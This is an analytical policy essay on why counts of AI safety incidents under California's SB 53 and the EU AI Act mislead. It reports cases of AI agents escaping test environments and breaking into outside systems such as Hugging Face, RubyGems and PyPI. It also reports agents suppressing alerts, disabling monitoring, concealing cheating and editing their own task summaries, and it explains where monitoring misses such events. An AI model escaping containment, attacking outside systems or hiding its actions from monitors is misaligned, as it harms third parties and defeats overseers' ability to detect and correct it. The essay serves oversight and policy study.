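| Agents that used the message board | about 1,200 |

*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the European think tank cep, reports that the agents started as separate test runs. OpenAI found the message board and shut down the agents' first attempt to coordinate. Within two days, a model that was still running had rebuilt the board, and the renewed cooperation led to the break-in. Counting attacks seems natural here because the agents worked together against one target, but an analyst could reasonably treat the events as one long incident or as two failures of containment.

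SB 53 requires a developer to report any critical safety incident involving "one or more" of its models, so a single report can cover two models. The law does not define "incident" on its own, and it has no comparable wording about agents, victims or repeated attempts.

Whether the law applies can also depend on what counts as one incident. Suppose 700 agents each cause $2 million in damage to a different company. The total of $1.4 billion exceeds California's threshold for a catastrophe if the damage is treated as a single incident. But if each company's loss is a separate incident, all 700 fall far below the threshold and the developer may have nothing to report, so splitting the event could lower the count from one to zero instead of raising it.

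*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticizes the EU's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that each incident is a single occurrence caused by one system. It gives the example of pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another and pushed prices up without explicit coordination. When several companies' systems cause harm together, every provider might file a report, or each might conclude that another company's system was responsible.

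Unofficial databases have the same problem. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news. The monitor lists the attack as *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). A month later it added *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026), about a model that escaped during trials of a new mode for long-running tasks. The two entries may describe the same event, in which case anyone who counts entries will count it twice.

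An authority can avoid most of this confusion by stating what it counts and publishing more than one number. For example, it could report "one incident, two models, about 700 agents", which is much harder to misread than "1".

### Where to set the threshold

California's high reporting threshold was a political compromise. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 the following year, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). After the Hugging Face attack, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, said Newsom should have signed SB 1047, according to Pho.

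Regulators and companies have practical reasons to want few reports. AI models misbehave in small ways all the time. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every attempt were reportable, Cal OES could receive thousands of reports about faked test results and overlook a report of an escaped agent. Reporting also takes engineers' and lawyers' time, perhaps while they are still trying to contain the problem. Jackson (2025) reported in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* that the expert report that preceded SB 53 recommended rules that were "not so burdensome as to curb innovation".

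Timothy Laseter, a business professor at the University of Virginia, worries that badly designed rules could reduce what governments learn. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026), he says companies might hide problems if they feared that a report would automatically bring punishment or a shutdown. He is mainly objecting to harsh consequences, and a law could lower its reporting threshold without penalizing companies for what they report.

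Arnold and Llerena favor a lower threshold. They argue that the government and the public would learn little from a law limited to mass harm that they would not already know. Collapsed power grids and mass deaths make the news anyway. The attack on Hugging Face did little lasting damage, but Booth notes that similar behavior inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. Officials who learn of a near miss like this may still have time to act. SB 53's findings describe reporting as a way to monitor "ongoing and emerging risks", which is difficult if reports arrive only after someone is hurt.

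They also think the cost objection is weak because the reporting duty is light. California's form must ask for the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Much of the work may be deciding whether an event qualifies, which the current definition makes hard. A company may need a full investigation to learn whether its model was deceptive or whether catastrophic risk has increased, even though reporting is meant to produce that information. A simpler rule, such as requiring a report of any unauthorized access to an outside system, could bring more reports with less legal analysis per report.

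A lower threshold would make the totals more informative statistically, because they would include more incidents. Under the Poisson model, a count of 4 is consistent with an expected number from about 1 to 10, while a count of 100 is consistent with about 81 to 122, a much narrower range relative to the count. But the larger count might be less complete, because near misses are easier to overlook than deaths and may leave no trace outside a company's own records. A low threshold therefore works only if companies keep good records and search them.

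Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a light report for a wide range of events and more demanding disclosures only for events that meet narrower definitions. They would set urgent deadlines only for the most severe events and let companies report many others periodically. An authority that adopted this approach would need to publish a separate count for each tier, because a single total would show a hundred minor escapes and one fatal accident as 101 incidents.

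### California's proposed changes

On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI laws, including how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The result, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 16 November. The California Government Operations Agency prepared it in consultation with Cal OES and outside experts, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Its recommendations are not binding and need the legislature's approval.

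The report recommends extending incident reporting to loss-of-control events such as the Hugging Face attack, according to the L.A. Times. It also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. The report's other recommendations include independent testing of models, wider whistleblower protection and a state power to order emergency shutdowns.

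The wider definition could change the count far more than the shorter deadline. With less time, companies would know less when they file, so Cal OES could expect rougher first reports and more amendments. Covering loss of control without injury would add a class of events that the present law mostly leaves out. The governor's announcement referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). If each had been reportable, California's total for 2026 could have been in the dozens instead of at or near zero.

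How many of these incidents would qualify depends on how legislators define loss of control. The Hugging Face agents broke out of an environment that OpenAI had tried to seal, which fits almost any definition. Anthropic's four incidents are less clear, because its models had instructions to attack simulated systems and reached real ones through the misconfigured connection. Depending on the definition, this could count as a loss of control, because the models reached systems that Anthropic had placed off limits, or as a human mistake.

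California would probably need a new law to make the change. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but not the definition of "critical safety incident". New York's law gives its new office more freedom, including the power to consider additional reporting requirements through regulation. The two states' definitions, which started out the same, could therefore diverge.

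California legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026. Counts made under any new definition would not be directly comparable with earlier ones. The report due on 1 January 2027 will cover incidents from a year when the original definition applied.

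## Which events developers detect

California's law requires a developer to report a critical safety incident only after discovering it, so a company that monitors its systems less can lawfully report fewer incidents.

According to the text in AGORA's archive, SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they identify critical safety incidents, but it sets no minimum level of monitoring. A developer could comply by committing to constant monitoring or only to occasional spot checks, and smaller frontier developers don't need a framework. The law also doesn't define "discovering" an incident. If monitoring software flags an event in March and nobody reads the alert until June, the developer could argue that the 15-day reporting period began in June.

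Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice must follow news reports, research papers and incident databases, and must give users, downstream developers and others a clear way to report incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). These measures help a company learn about incidents that somebody else has already noticed.

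### How incidents come to light

Developers rely heavily on software to monitor AI agents because agents produce far more text than people could read. Live monitoring checks an agent's actions as it works and can stop them. After the agent has finished, offline monitoring examines its transcript, which records what it read, wrote and did.

Before July 2026, Anthropic's monitoring of its own tests had large gaps. The company monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally used software to review only a sample of transcripts afterwards (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Sampling works poorly for rare events, because a company that reviews a random 10% of its transcripts will miss, on average, 90% of the incidents that each appear in a single transcript.

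An alert also has to reach someone who takes it seriously. Anthropic uses similar software to find flaws in the environments where it trains its models, and found that human reviewers had dismissed some valid warnings as false alarms.

A company whose own monitoring misses an incident may still learn of it from a victim or an outside researcher, or find it later by searching old records. All three happened in 2026.

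### Anthropic's search of its old records

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched for cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. On the first day of the search, 23 July 2026, it found suspicious transcripts and stopped all such tests. It identified three incidents the next day, notified the affected organizations and its testing partner, Irregular, on 27 July, and published its findings on 30 July.

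The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one run in 23,500. The earliest dated from April. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In the last, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

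The first search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, so it missed the fourth incident, a single run from January in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic noticed the omission in August, while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

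The wider search is good evidence that Anthropic had not overlooked dozens of similar incidents, but it could have missed a few. The search found all four known incidents, but a search with a 47% chance of spotting each one would do so about 5% of the time, so this result rules out only detection rates below about 47% at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic already knew about these four, which all came from one partner's tests, and an unfamiliar kind of incident might be harder to find.

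The total of four also depends on what Anthropic chose to count. The company excluded near misses it had found, in which its models used configuration errors but did not break into anything outside the test environment. It also excluded an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.

#### Dating incidents by event or by discovery

The same four incidents produce different curves depending on which date an analyst uses.

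| Period in 2026 | Incidents that occurred | Incidents Anthropic discovered | Incidents Anthropic published |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| February and March | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| April to 23 July | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 to 31 July | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| August | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| September | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic's incident count by date of discovery was zero for more than six months, then three in one day. The count jumped because the company started searching transcripts it already had.

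Claude's behavior varied between models. In a simulation of a similar exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 22% for the older Opus 4.7 and about a third for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns against relying on the exact rates because the simulation software tried to provoke bad behavior. A chart of incidents by discovery date would not show even large differences between models, because Anthropic found the Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 incidents on the same day.

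A chart by date of event is more useful for studying the models, but it keeps changing for longer. On 30 July it would have shown no incidents before April, but six weeks later it would have shown one in January.

California could plot incidents both by when they occurred and by when they were discovered, because its reporting form includes the date of the incident, and the filing date will be close to the date of discovery if developers report on time. But its annual totals cover the incidents reviewed since the previous report, so they will mostly reflect when incidents were discovered unless Cal OES also breaks them down by date of occurrence.

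### Incidents that outsiders noticed first

Victims sometimes notice an attack quickly without knowing that an AI system carried it out. OpenAI's agents began creating accounts on the software registry RubyGems on 11 May 2026, at a rate of one every two to three minutes. They uploaded hundreds of files, and RubyGems closed registration for four days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident*.

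RubyGems' security team announced the attack on 12 May, but outside researchers did not publicly connect it to OpenAI until September. Many of the uploaded packages had "oai" in their name, author field or email address. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, suggests that OpenAI had not told RubyGems either because it could not find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face incident, or because it knew and chose not to say.

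Reuters' reporting supports the first explanation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* cites two people familiar with the matter, who said OpenAI employees learned of their AI's role only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, uncovered it. If this account is right and the attack had been reportable in California, the 15 days would have started about four months after the event.

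Similarly, security systems removed Claude's package from PyPI within an hour, but Anthropic identified the upload as an AI incident only through a search weeks or months later. A victim's security log may therefore contain an AI incident that neither the victim nor the developer has recognized as one.

Late discovery can also allow further harm. In September, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found evidence that OpenAI agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. Other researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for a way in, although nothing indicates that they succeeded then. Wiedermann-Moeller argues that detecting this activity in May could have prevented the July break-in.

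OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. Its August report mentioned a stolen credential, but researchers told Reuters that the probing went beyond what OpenAI had described. OpenAI has acknowledged that "some early signals" should have led it to respond sooner.

OpenAI's confirmation came nearly four months after the agents' first edits to the German wiki. Researchers could inspect those edits, like the RubyGems uploads, because they were on a public website. An attack on a private company's server usually leaves evidence only in the victim's and the developer's logs, and the two organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the attacks on them. Outside researchers can therefore prove that a developer missed some incidents, but they have little chance of finding incidents on private systems.

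### Internal use, private accounts and open-weight models

When a company uses a model only internally, no customers can complain about it, and outsiders learn of an incident only if it affects their own systems or an employee speaks up. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its advanced agents, so some internal use may still go unmonitored.

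SB 53 gives California another source of information about internal use. Large frontier developers must send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months by default. Officials may learn of a danger from these summaries before an incident occurs, but they cannot learn of an incident the developer has not noticed.

Developers may also miss events during outside testing, because the tests run on the testers' systems and the testers may hold the network logs. When partners test unreleased Anthropic models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, the company now asks them to monitor every run live and alert a person if the model goes beyond the permitted targets.

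Privacy limits what a developer can see of ordinary customers' activity. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing by default. If the January incident had happened in a customer's account and nobody had flagged it, Anthropic would probably have deleted the transcript months before its August search.

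Developers are likely to detect the smallest share of incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer receives no transcripts and may not know who is using the model. It can learn of an incident only from victims, users, researchers or the news, so the external monitoring in the EU's Code matters most for these models. A low count from a developer of open-weight models may reflect this lack of information more than the safety of its models.

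### The records needed to recognize an incident

A log entry may show that an agent connected to a company's server, but the agent might have had permission. To determine whether anything went wrong, an investigator also needs the agent's instructions and a record of what it did.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep a full activity log, including prompts, material the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions and the time of each step. They also recommend recording the exact system version, so that investigators can group incidents with a common cause, and details of any tools the agent used. If an agent logged in to a website, for example, the record should show whether a user gave it the password or it got access some other way.

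Whether an event is legally reportable can depend on these records. California's deception category requires that the model deceived its developer, which an investigator may be unable to judge from the model's actions alone. The model's written reasoning can help, although Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match the process that produced the actions.

Companies have to keep these records continuously, before they know of any incident. According to act legal, the Commission requires this because early signs of an incident are often scattered, overwritten or lost by the time a provider learns of it.

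The AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems will require companies to keep logs for at least six months. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) warns that this may be too short for attacks that build up gradually. It adds that the rules do not specify how to record an agent's use of tools, changes to its memory or tasks it delegates to other agents. Anthropic found its January incident in August, when a company that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have had the logs from the incident.

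### How better monitoring could change the counts

Detection rates may not stay low, because AI systems can now read far more transcripts than people practically could. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to spend one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed. If other developers run similar searches, the share of incidents they detect could rise within months.

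Filings would then rise, and might fall again once developers had cleared the backlog, even if the number of incidents stayed the same. Suppose 20 reportable incidents occur every year and developers report 80% of those they detect. In the first year they detect five and file four reports. In the second year, better monitoring detects 15 of the new incidents, and a search of old records finds ten of the 15 missed the year before, so developers file 20 reports. In the third year they again detect 15 new incidents but find no old ones, so they file 12 reports.

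Live monitoring can lower the count instead. Anthropic's new software blocks an attempted escape before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. A blocked attempt will usually be a near miss that no authority counts. A company that improves both kinds of monitoring will know more about its systems, but its filings could rise or fall.

How much these tools will catch is also uncertain. When Anthropic tested them on its first three incidents, the live monitors reliably detected the behavior. One of its offline monitors would have flagged two incidents but probably missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers the most concerning. Anthropic had already studied these incidents, so the monitors may do worse on new ones. Pustozerova and colleagues still list automatically detecting security incidents in AI agents as an open research problem.

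Monitoring is also unlikely to improve everywhere at once. Some companies will adopt the new tools sooner than others, and the tools cannot read transcripts that a developer never receives or has already deleted.

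## Why companies file reports or withhold them

A developer that detects a possible incident still has to decide whether to report it. These decisions determine f, the share of detected reportable incidents that developers report to an authority. The decision is easy if a model's escape kills someone, but many of the best-known incidents of 2026 were borderline. In a borderline case, a company can weigh the risks of reporting against the risks of staying silent.

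### The cost of filing and the cost of silence

In a hypothetical example, an AI agent escapes from a test at a large frontier developer and hides part of what it did. Nobody is hurt, and nobody outside the company notices. The company's lawyers estimate a 50% chance that a court would consider this a critical safety incident under California's SB 53.

If a company files a report, its engineers and lawyers spend time on it, and officials may start an investigation. The facts could then become public, damage the company's reputation, reveal how it trains and tests its models, or give someone grounds to sue.

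Lawsuits are a realistic worry for companies, because each incident that becomes public gives plaintiffs more material. In November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws on press reports of AI agents that got into an Australian health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall around Georgia's vote counts.

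If the company stays silent, it pays only if the event comes out some other way, perhaps through a victim, a researcher or an employee. The expected cost of silence is:

chance of exposure × (chance that the event was reportable × fine + other losses)

The table assumes a 10% chance of exposure and SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation. All the other figures are invented.

| Choice | Possible cost | Chance | Amount | Expected cost |
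|---|---|---|---|---|
| File | Staff and lawyers' time | 100% | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| File | Government investigation | 20% | $4 million | $0.8 million |
| File | Lawsuits | 5% | $14 million | $0.7 million |
| File | Damaged reputation, lost trade secrets | 10% | $3 million | $0.3 million |
| Stay silent | Fine | 5% | $1 million | $0.05 million |
| Stay silent | Investigation, lawsuits and lost trust after exposure | 10% | $10 million | $1 million |

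Filing costs a company $2 million on average and not filing costs $1.05 million, so a company that cared only about money would not file. The fine would have to rise from $1 million to $20 million for the two choices to cost the same.

The chance of exposure matters much more. If it is 19%, reporting and staying silent cost about the same. If it is 30%, staying silent costs $3.15 million. Companies therefore have more reason to report events that left traces on other people's systems than events confined to their own.

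The example shows why California's fine may be a weak incentive, although real companies cannot know these numbers precisely, and their executives may want to obey the law or warn others even when reporting hurts the company. The fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that can be fined, and smaller frontier developers are exempt from it. However, it applies per violation, so a company that withheld 30 reportable incidents could owe up to $30 million.

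In the EU, filing could be the cheaper choice by the same calculation. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine of 3% is €300 million, and a 5% chance of paying it has an expected cost of €15 million. Even a fine of a tenth of the maximum would make withholding a report more expensive than filing it. A company might therefore report an event in the EU but not in California if the event was borderline under both laws.

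### How borderline judgments lower the count

A company can report fewer events than legislators hoped without knowingly breaking the law. Suppose two companies each have ten borderline events in a year, and a well-informed lawyer would give each event a 40% chance of being reportable. The first company reports only events that are more likely than not to qualify, so it files nothing. The second reports any event with at least a 20% chance of qualifying, so it files ten reports.

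An official who knew all the facts would, on average, classify four of each company's ten events as reportable. The first company's count is too low and the second's is too high, although they had equally dangerous years. Both companies followed reasonable policies, and a court might accept the first company's reading of the law in every case.

Companies have particular discretion over whether to report deception, because that category depends on their own judgment of catastrophic risk. They also decide how thoroughly to investigate. A company that fixes a problem without establishing whether the model deceived anyone may never learn that it had something to report.

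OpenAI's handling of the German wiki episode is an example of such reasoning. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials knew about the episode and chose not to disclose it, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. OpenAI later said that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported. The EU's Code of Practice did not settle whether the episode was reportable, because the episode does not fit the code's reporting categories cleanly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

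OpenAI's second reason could badly distort a count if companies applied it widely. A company that skips events resembling earlier ones would report a new kind of misbehavior once and then stop, so the count would stay low even if the misbehavior happened every week.

### Why companies might report more than they must

Companies also have incentives to report, including caution, because a missing report can look like a cover-up while an unnecessary one wastes some time. Caution favors reporting more strongly when officials are already investigating, because a report then adds less trouble and an unreported incident is more likely to be exposed. In the worked example, suppose an existing investigation raises the chance of exposure to 50%. Filing then costs $1.2 million, since the company faces the investigation either way, while staying silent costs $5.25 million. OpenAI's filing about the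 wiki, which it may not have owed the EU, would fit this pattern.

A company that discloses an incident first can also explain the cause and describe its fixes before anyone else gives a less flattering account. Anthropic disclosed its first three break-ins six days after identifying them. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including the RubyGems attack, only after outsiders had made them public, so its first statements had to respond to other people's findings. Early disclosure doesn't guarantee that others will accept the company's account, though. California has dismissed OpenAI's own accounts of the Hugging Face attack as "self-serving".

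Legal wording can make reporting less risky. The EU Code says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which stops an opponent from treating the report itself as a confession. The clause doesn't protect a company from the underlying facts, so one that fears an investigation may still hesitate to report. Aviation regulators go further than the Code by promising some leniency to people who report their own mistakes.

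Companies also have more reason to disclose incidents when their competitors do. An admission does less damage when rivals have made similar ones, and a company that reports nothing may have to explain why it found nothing. In the months before September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI all disclosed incidents months after they had happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Disclosures may therefore cluster in time even if incidents do not.

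In the worked example, modest changes to the assumptions can reverse the decision, so theory alone cannot show whether companies report too little or too much. Data on filings would help, but no authority has published any. The most detailed evidence so far is about what one company told the public.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced in September 2026 that he was investigating the Hugging Face attack. He sent OpenAI a subpoena later that month and sued the company on 16 November.

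The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It describes the Hugging Face attack as part of a pattern in which OpenAI's agents also attacked code repositories, websites and foreign government databases, and gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.

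On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent allegedly escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. It says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The company allegedly responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state also alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking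 risks* (2026).

No court has ruled on these allegations, and OpenAI disputes several of them. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He denied that the company had stonewalled and said it had briefed the Attorney General's Office several times (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack, its stronger safeguards and its new disclosure framework (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

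The state brought the case under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law instead of seeking SB 53's fine for failing to report. It wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If the court counted 80 violations by each, the penalties would total $400,000. A court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models, or to give up profits, could cost far more.

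The suit shows that both disclosure and secrecy can create legal risk. California based its case partly on what OpenAI had not disclosed and partly on the company's own publications. For example, Bonta cited its October report that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That use of the report might lead a cautious lawyer at another company to conclude that publishing less is safer.

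#### What 27 out of 80 measures

By the time of the lawsuit, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents, according to International Business Times UK's account of the complaint. If those 27 are among the more than 80 that OpenAI told investigators about, the company had made public at most a third of them and had not made public at least 54.

This percentage measures public disclosure. Completeness under SB 53 would require different figures.

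| Measure | Incidents disclosed or filed | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure by OpenAI | 27 loss-of-control incidents | More than 80 that it told investigators about | At most about 34% |
| Completeness under SB 53 | Critical safety incidents that OpenAI reported to the state | All critical safety incidents involving its models, detected or not | Unknown |

OpenAI could have filed reports with Cal OES that the public never saw, or published accounts of incidents without filing anything. Most of the 80 incidents were probably not reportable, because SB 53 usually requires companies to report a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) in September that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover events like those at OpenAI.

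If none of the 80 met the legal definition, OpenAI owed California no reports about them. If five did, OpenAI could have filed every required report by reporting those five, while publishing only a third of the 80. The count of 80 also excludes incidents that OpenAI never noticed and, because it covers only testing, any that happened while customers were using its products.

The number 80 in the state's complaint refers to losses of control, which could include an agent that reached the internet and did nothing harmful there, so it does not mean 80 successful attacks. Bonta later called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents", and a document from his office described at least 80 reported "cyber incidents", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. A reader who saw only these later phrases could easily think there had been 80 break-ins. The number 27 has caused less confusion,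 but it also appears in coverage of a separate matter, in which one OpenAI model edited its own task summaries.

OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. The state disagrees and points to an agent that hacked an Australian government health statistics portal in June. Outsiders can't settle this from the total alone. They would need to know, for each incident, what the agent accessed, whether anyone suffered harm and when OpenAI found out.

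The lawsuit may produce some of that information. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the exchange of evidence before trial could provide a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that this won't happen if the case settles first.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September 2026, two months before the lawsuit, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of worrying behavior. "Misalignment" here means behavior that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits, so the framework covers far more than SB 53 does. OpenAI conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

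Any employee can flag a possible case. Safety and alignment staff then investigate what happened, check whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI behaviour* describes three tracks:

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
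| Large investigation | No fixed timetable |

Complex cases may take longer to disclose for good reasons, such as warning victims first. But OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have been on the slowest track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The public may therefore hear about small problems within days but wait months to hear about the most serious ones, so a list of recent disclosures could make OpenAI's incidents look milder than they are.

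The six initial reports illustrate the lower end of the scale. In October 2025, a model that could not find a source for its answer uploaded a file to a public hosting service and tried to cite it. In April 2026, a group of agents told to use only local files shared them over the internet. During training, an unreleased model wrote instructions telling an agent to ignore OpenAI's rules and conceal its cheating. OpenAI warned that the reports were not a full account of known cases and did not show how often misalignment occurs.

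The framework could still change how OpenAI handles borderline events. The company promised to favor transparency even when it is unsure how significant an event is, which reverses the approach it took to the wiki. An employee's flag also creates a record that investigators could use to show that the company knew about an event, if executives ignore the flag and the event later becomes public.

OpenAI still decides for itself what to publish, and it can change the framework at any time. Johnston therefore wants current laws expanded to cover such incidents. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) called for mandatory independent audits in a letter to OpenAI dated 9 September. Such audits would give outsiders access to cases that the company chose not to publish. OpenAI says it is working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government.

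### Whistleblowers and reports from the public

Employees may know about an incident that their company has decided not to report. In the worked example, if the possibility of a whistleblower raised the chance of exposure from 10% to 25%, silence would cost $2.6 million and filing would become the cheaper choice. A whistleblower channel can therefore increase filings even if nobody uses it, as long as executives think somebody might.

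SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish employees who warn the Attorney General or federal authorities about a serious danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who sees an alarming transcript, or a contractor who runs tests, may not qualify. Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

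Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments to the bill for narrowing who is protected and weakening safeguards that critics had wanted. California's general whistleblower law protects a wider range of workers who report what they reasonably believe is illegal. That law helps less with borderline events, because an employee who reports an escape that hurt nobody may be describing something legal.

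Employees also face pressure to keep quiet that the law may not remove. If California's allegation about OpenAI is true, some staff had reason to do so even while the company was under investigation. Others have spoken anonymously to journalists, and Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI staff member who told Time about related incidents inside the company. These accounts can alert officials to a problem, but they rarely contain enough detail to add an incident to a count.

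These employee warnings go to the Attorney General, so an increase in them would not raise Cal OES's total unless they led to a filing or Cal OES learned of the incident some other way. If companies filed fewer reports and their employees complained more, the count in Cal OES's annual report could fall while the Attorney General's rose.

Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to Cal OES. This could help with cases like RubyGems and the German wiki, where outsiders found the evidence. But outsiders will often struggle to explain on the reporting form why an incident qualifies. Victims may not realize that an AI agent was responsible, and a researcher who recognizes the agent may not know whether it deceived its developer. Cal OES may also receive mistaken or duplicate reports, so it would need to check reports before counting them.

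Public reports are little help with incidents confined to a company's own computers, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on OpenAI's internal systems.

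## What medicine and transport show about incomplete reporting

Outsiders cannot yet measure how complete AI incident reporting is, because no authority is known to have published even a count of filings. Hospitals, drug regulators and airlines have run reporting systems for decades, and researchers have checked some of those systems against independent records of what happened. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report that preceded SB 53, supported "adverse event reporting" for AI, a term also used in medicine.

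### Drug reactions

Doctors and pharmacists who suspect that a medicine has harmed a patient can report it to a monitoring system. Researchers can estimate how many reactions go unreported by collecting data intensively on a group of patients and comparing the reactions they find with those in the system. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that made this comparison. In the median study, 94% of the reactions found had not been reported.

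In the middle half of the studies, between 82% and 98% of reactions went unreported. A regulator with 100 reports would estimate about 560 reactions if 18% were reported, and 5,000 if 2% were. Because these rates vary so much, an analyst can't correct a count of AI filings by borrowing a typical figure from medicine.

Serious drug reactions were not always reported to regulators more often than other reactions. In general practice, the median share unreported was 80% for more serious reactions and 95% for all reactions. In hospitals, the median was 95% even for serious reactions. Across 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

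Whether a drug reaction gets reported may depend more on local habits than on its severity. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction that destroys the skin. Canada's monitoring program received reports of only 4% of 674 cases over six years. The same review describes an Australian center where 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. Doctors in either country could hardly overlook such reactions, so the difference probably came mostly from whether they decided to report them.

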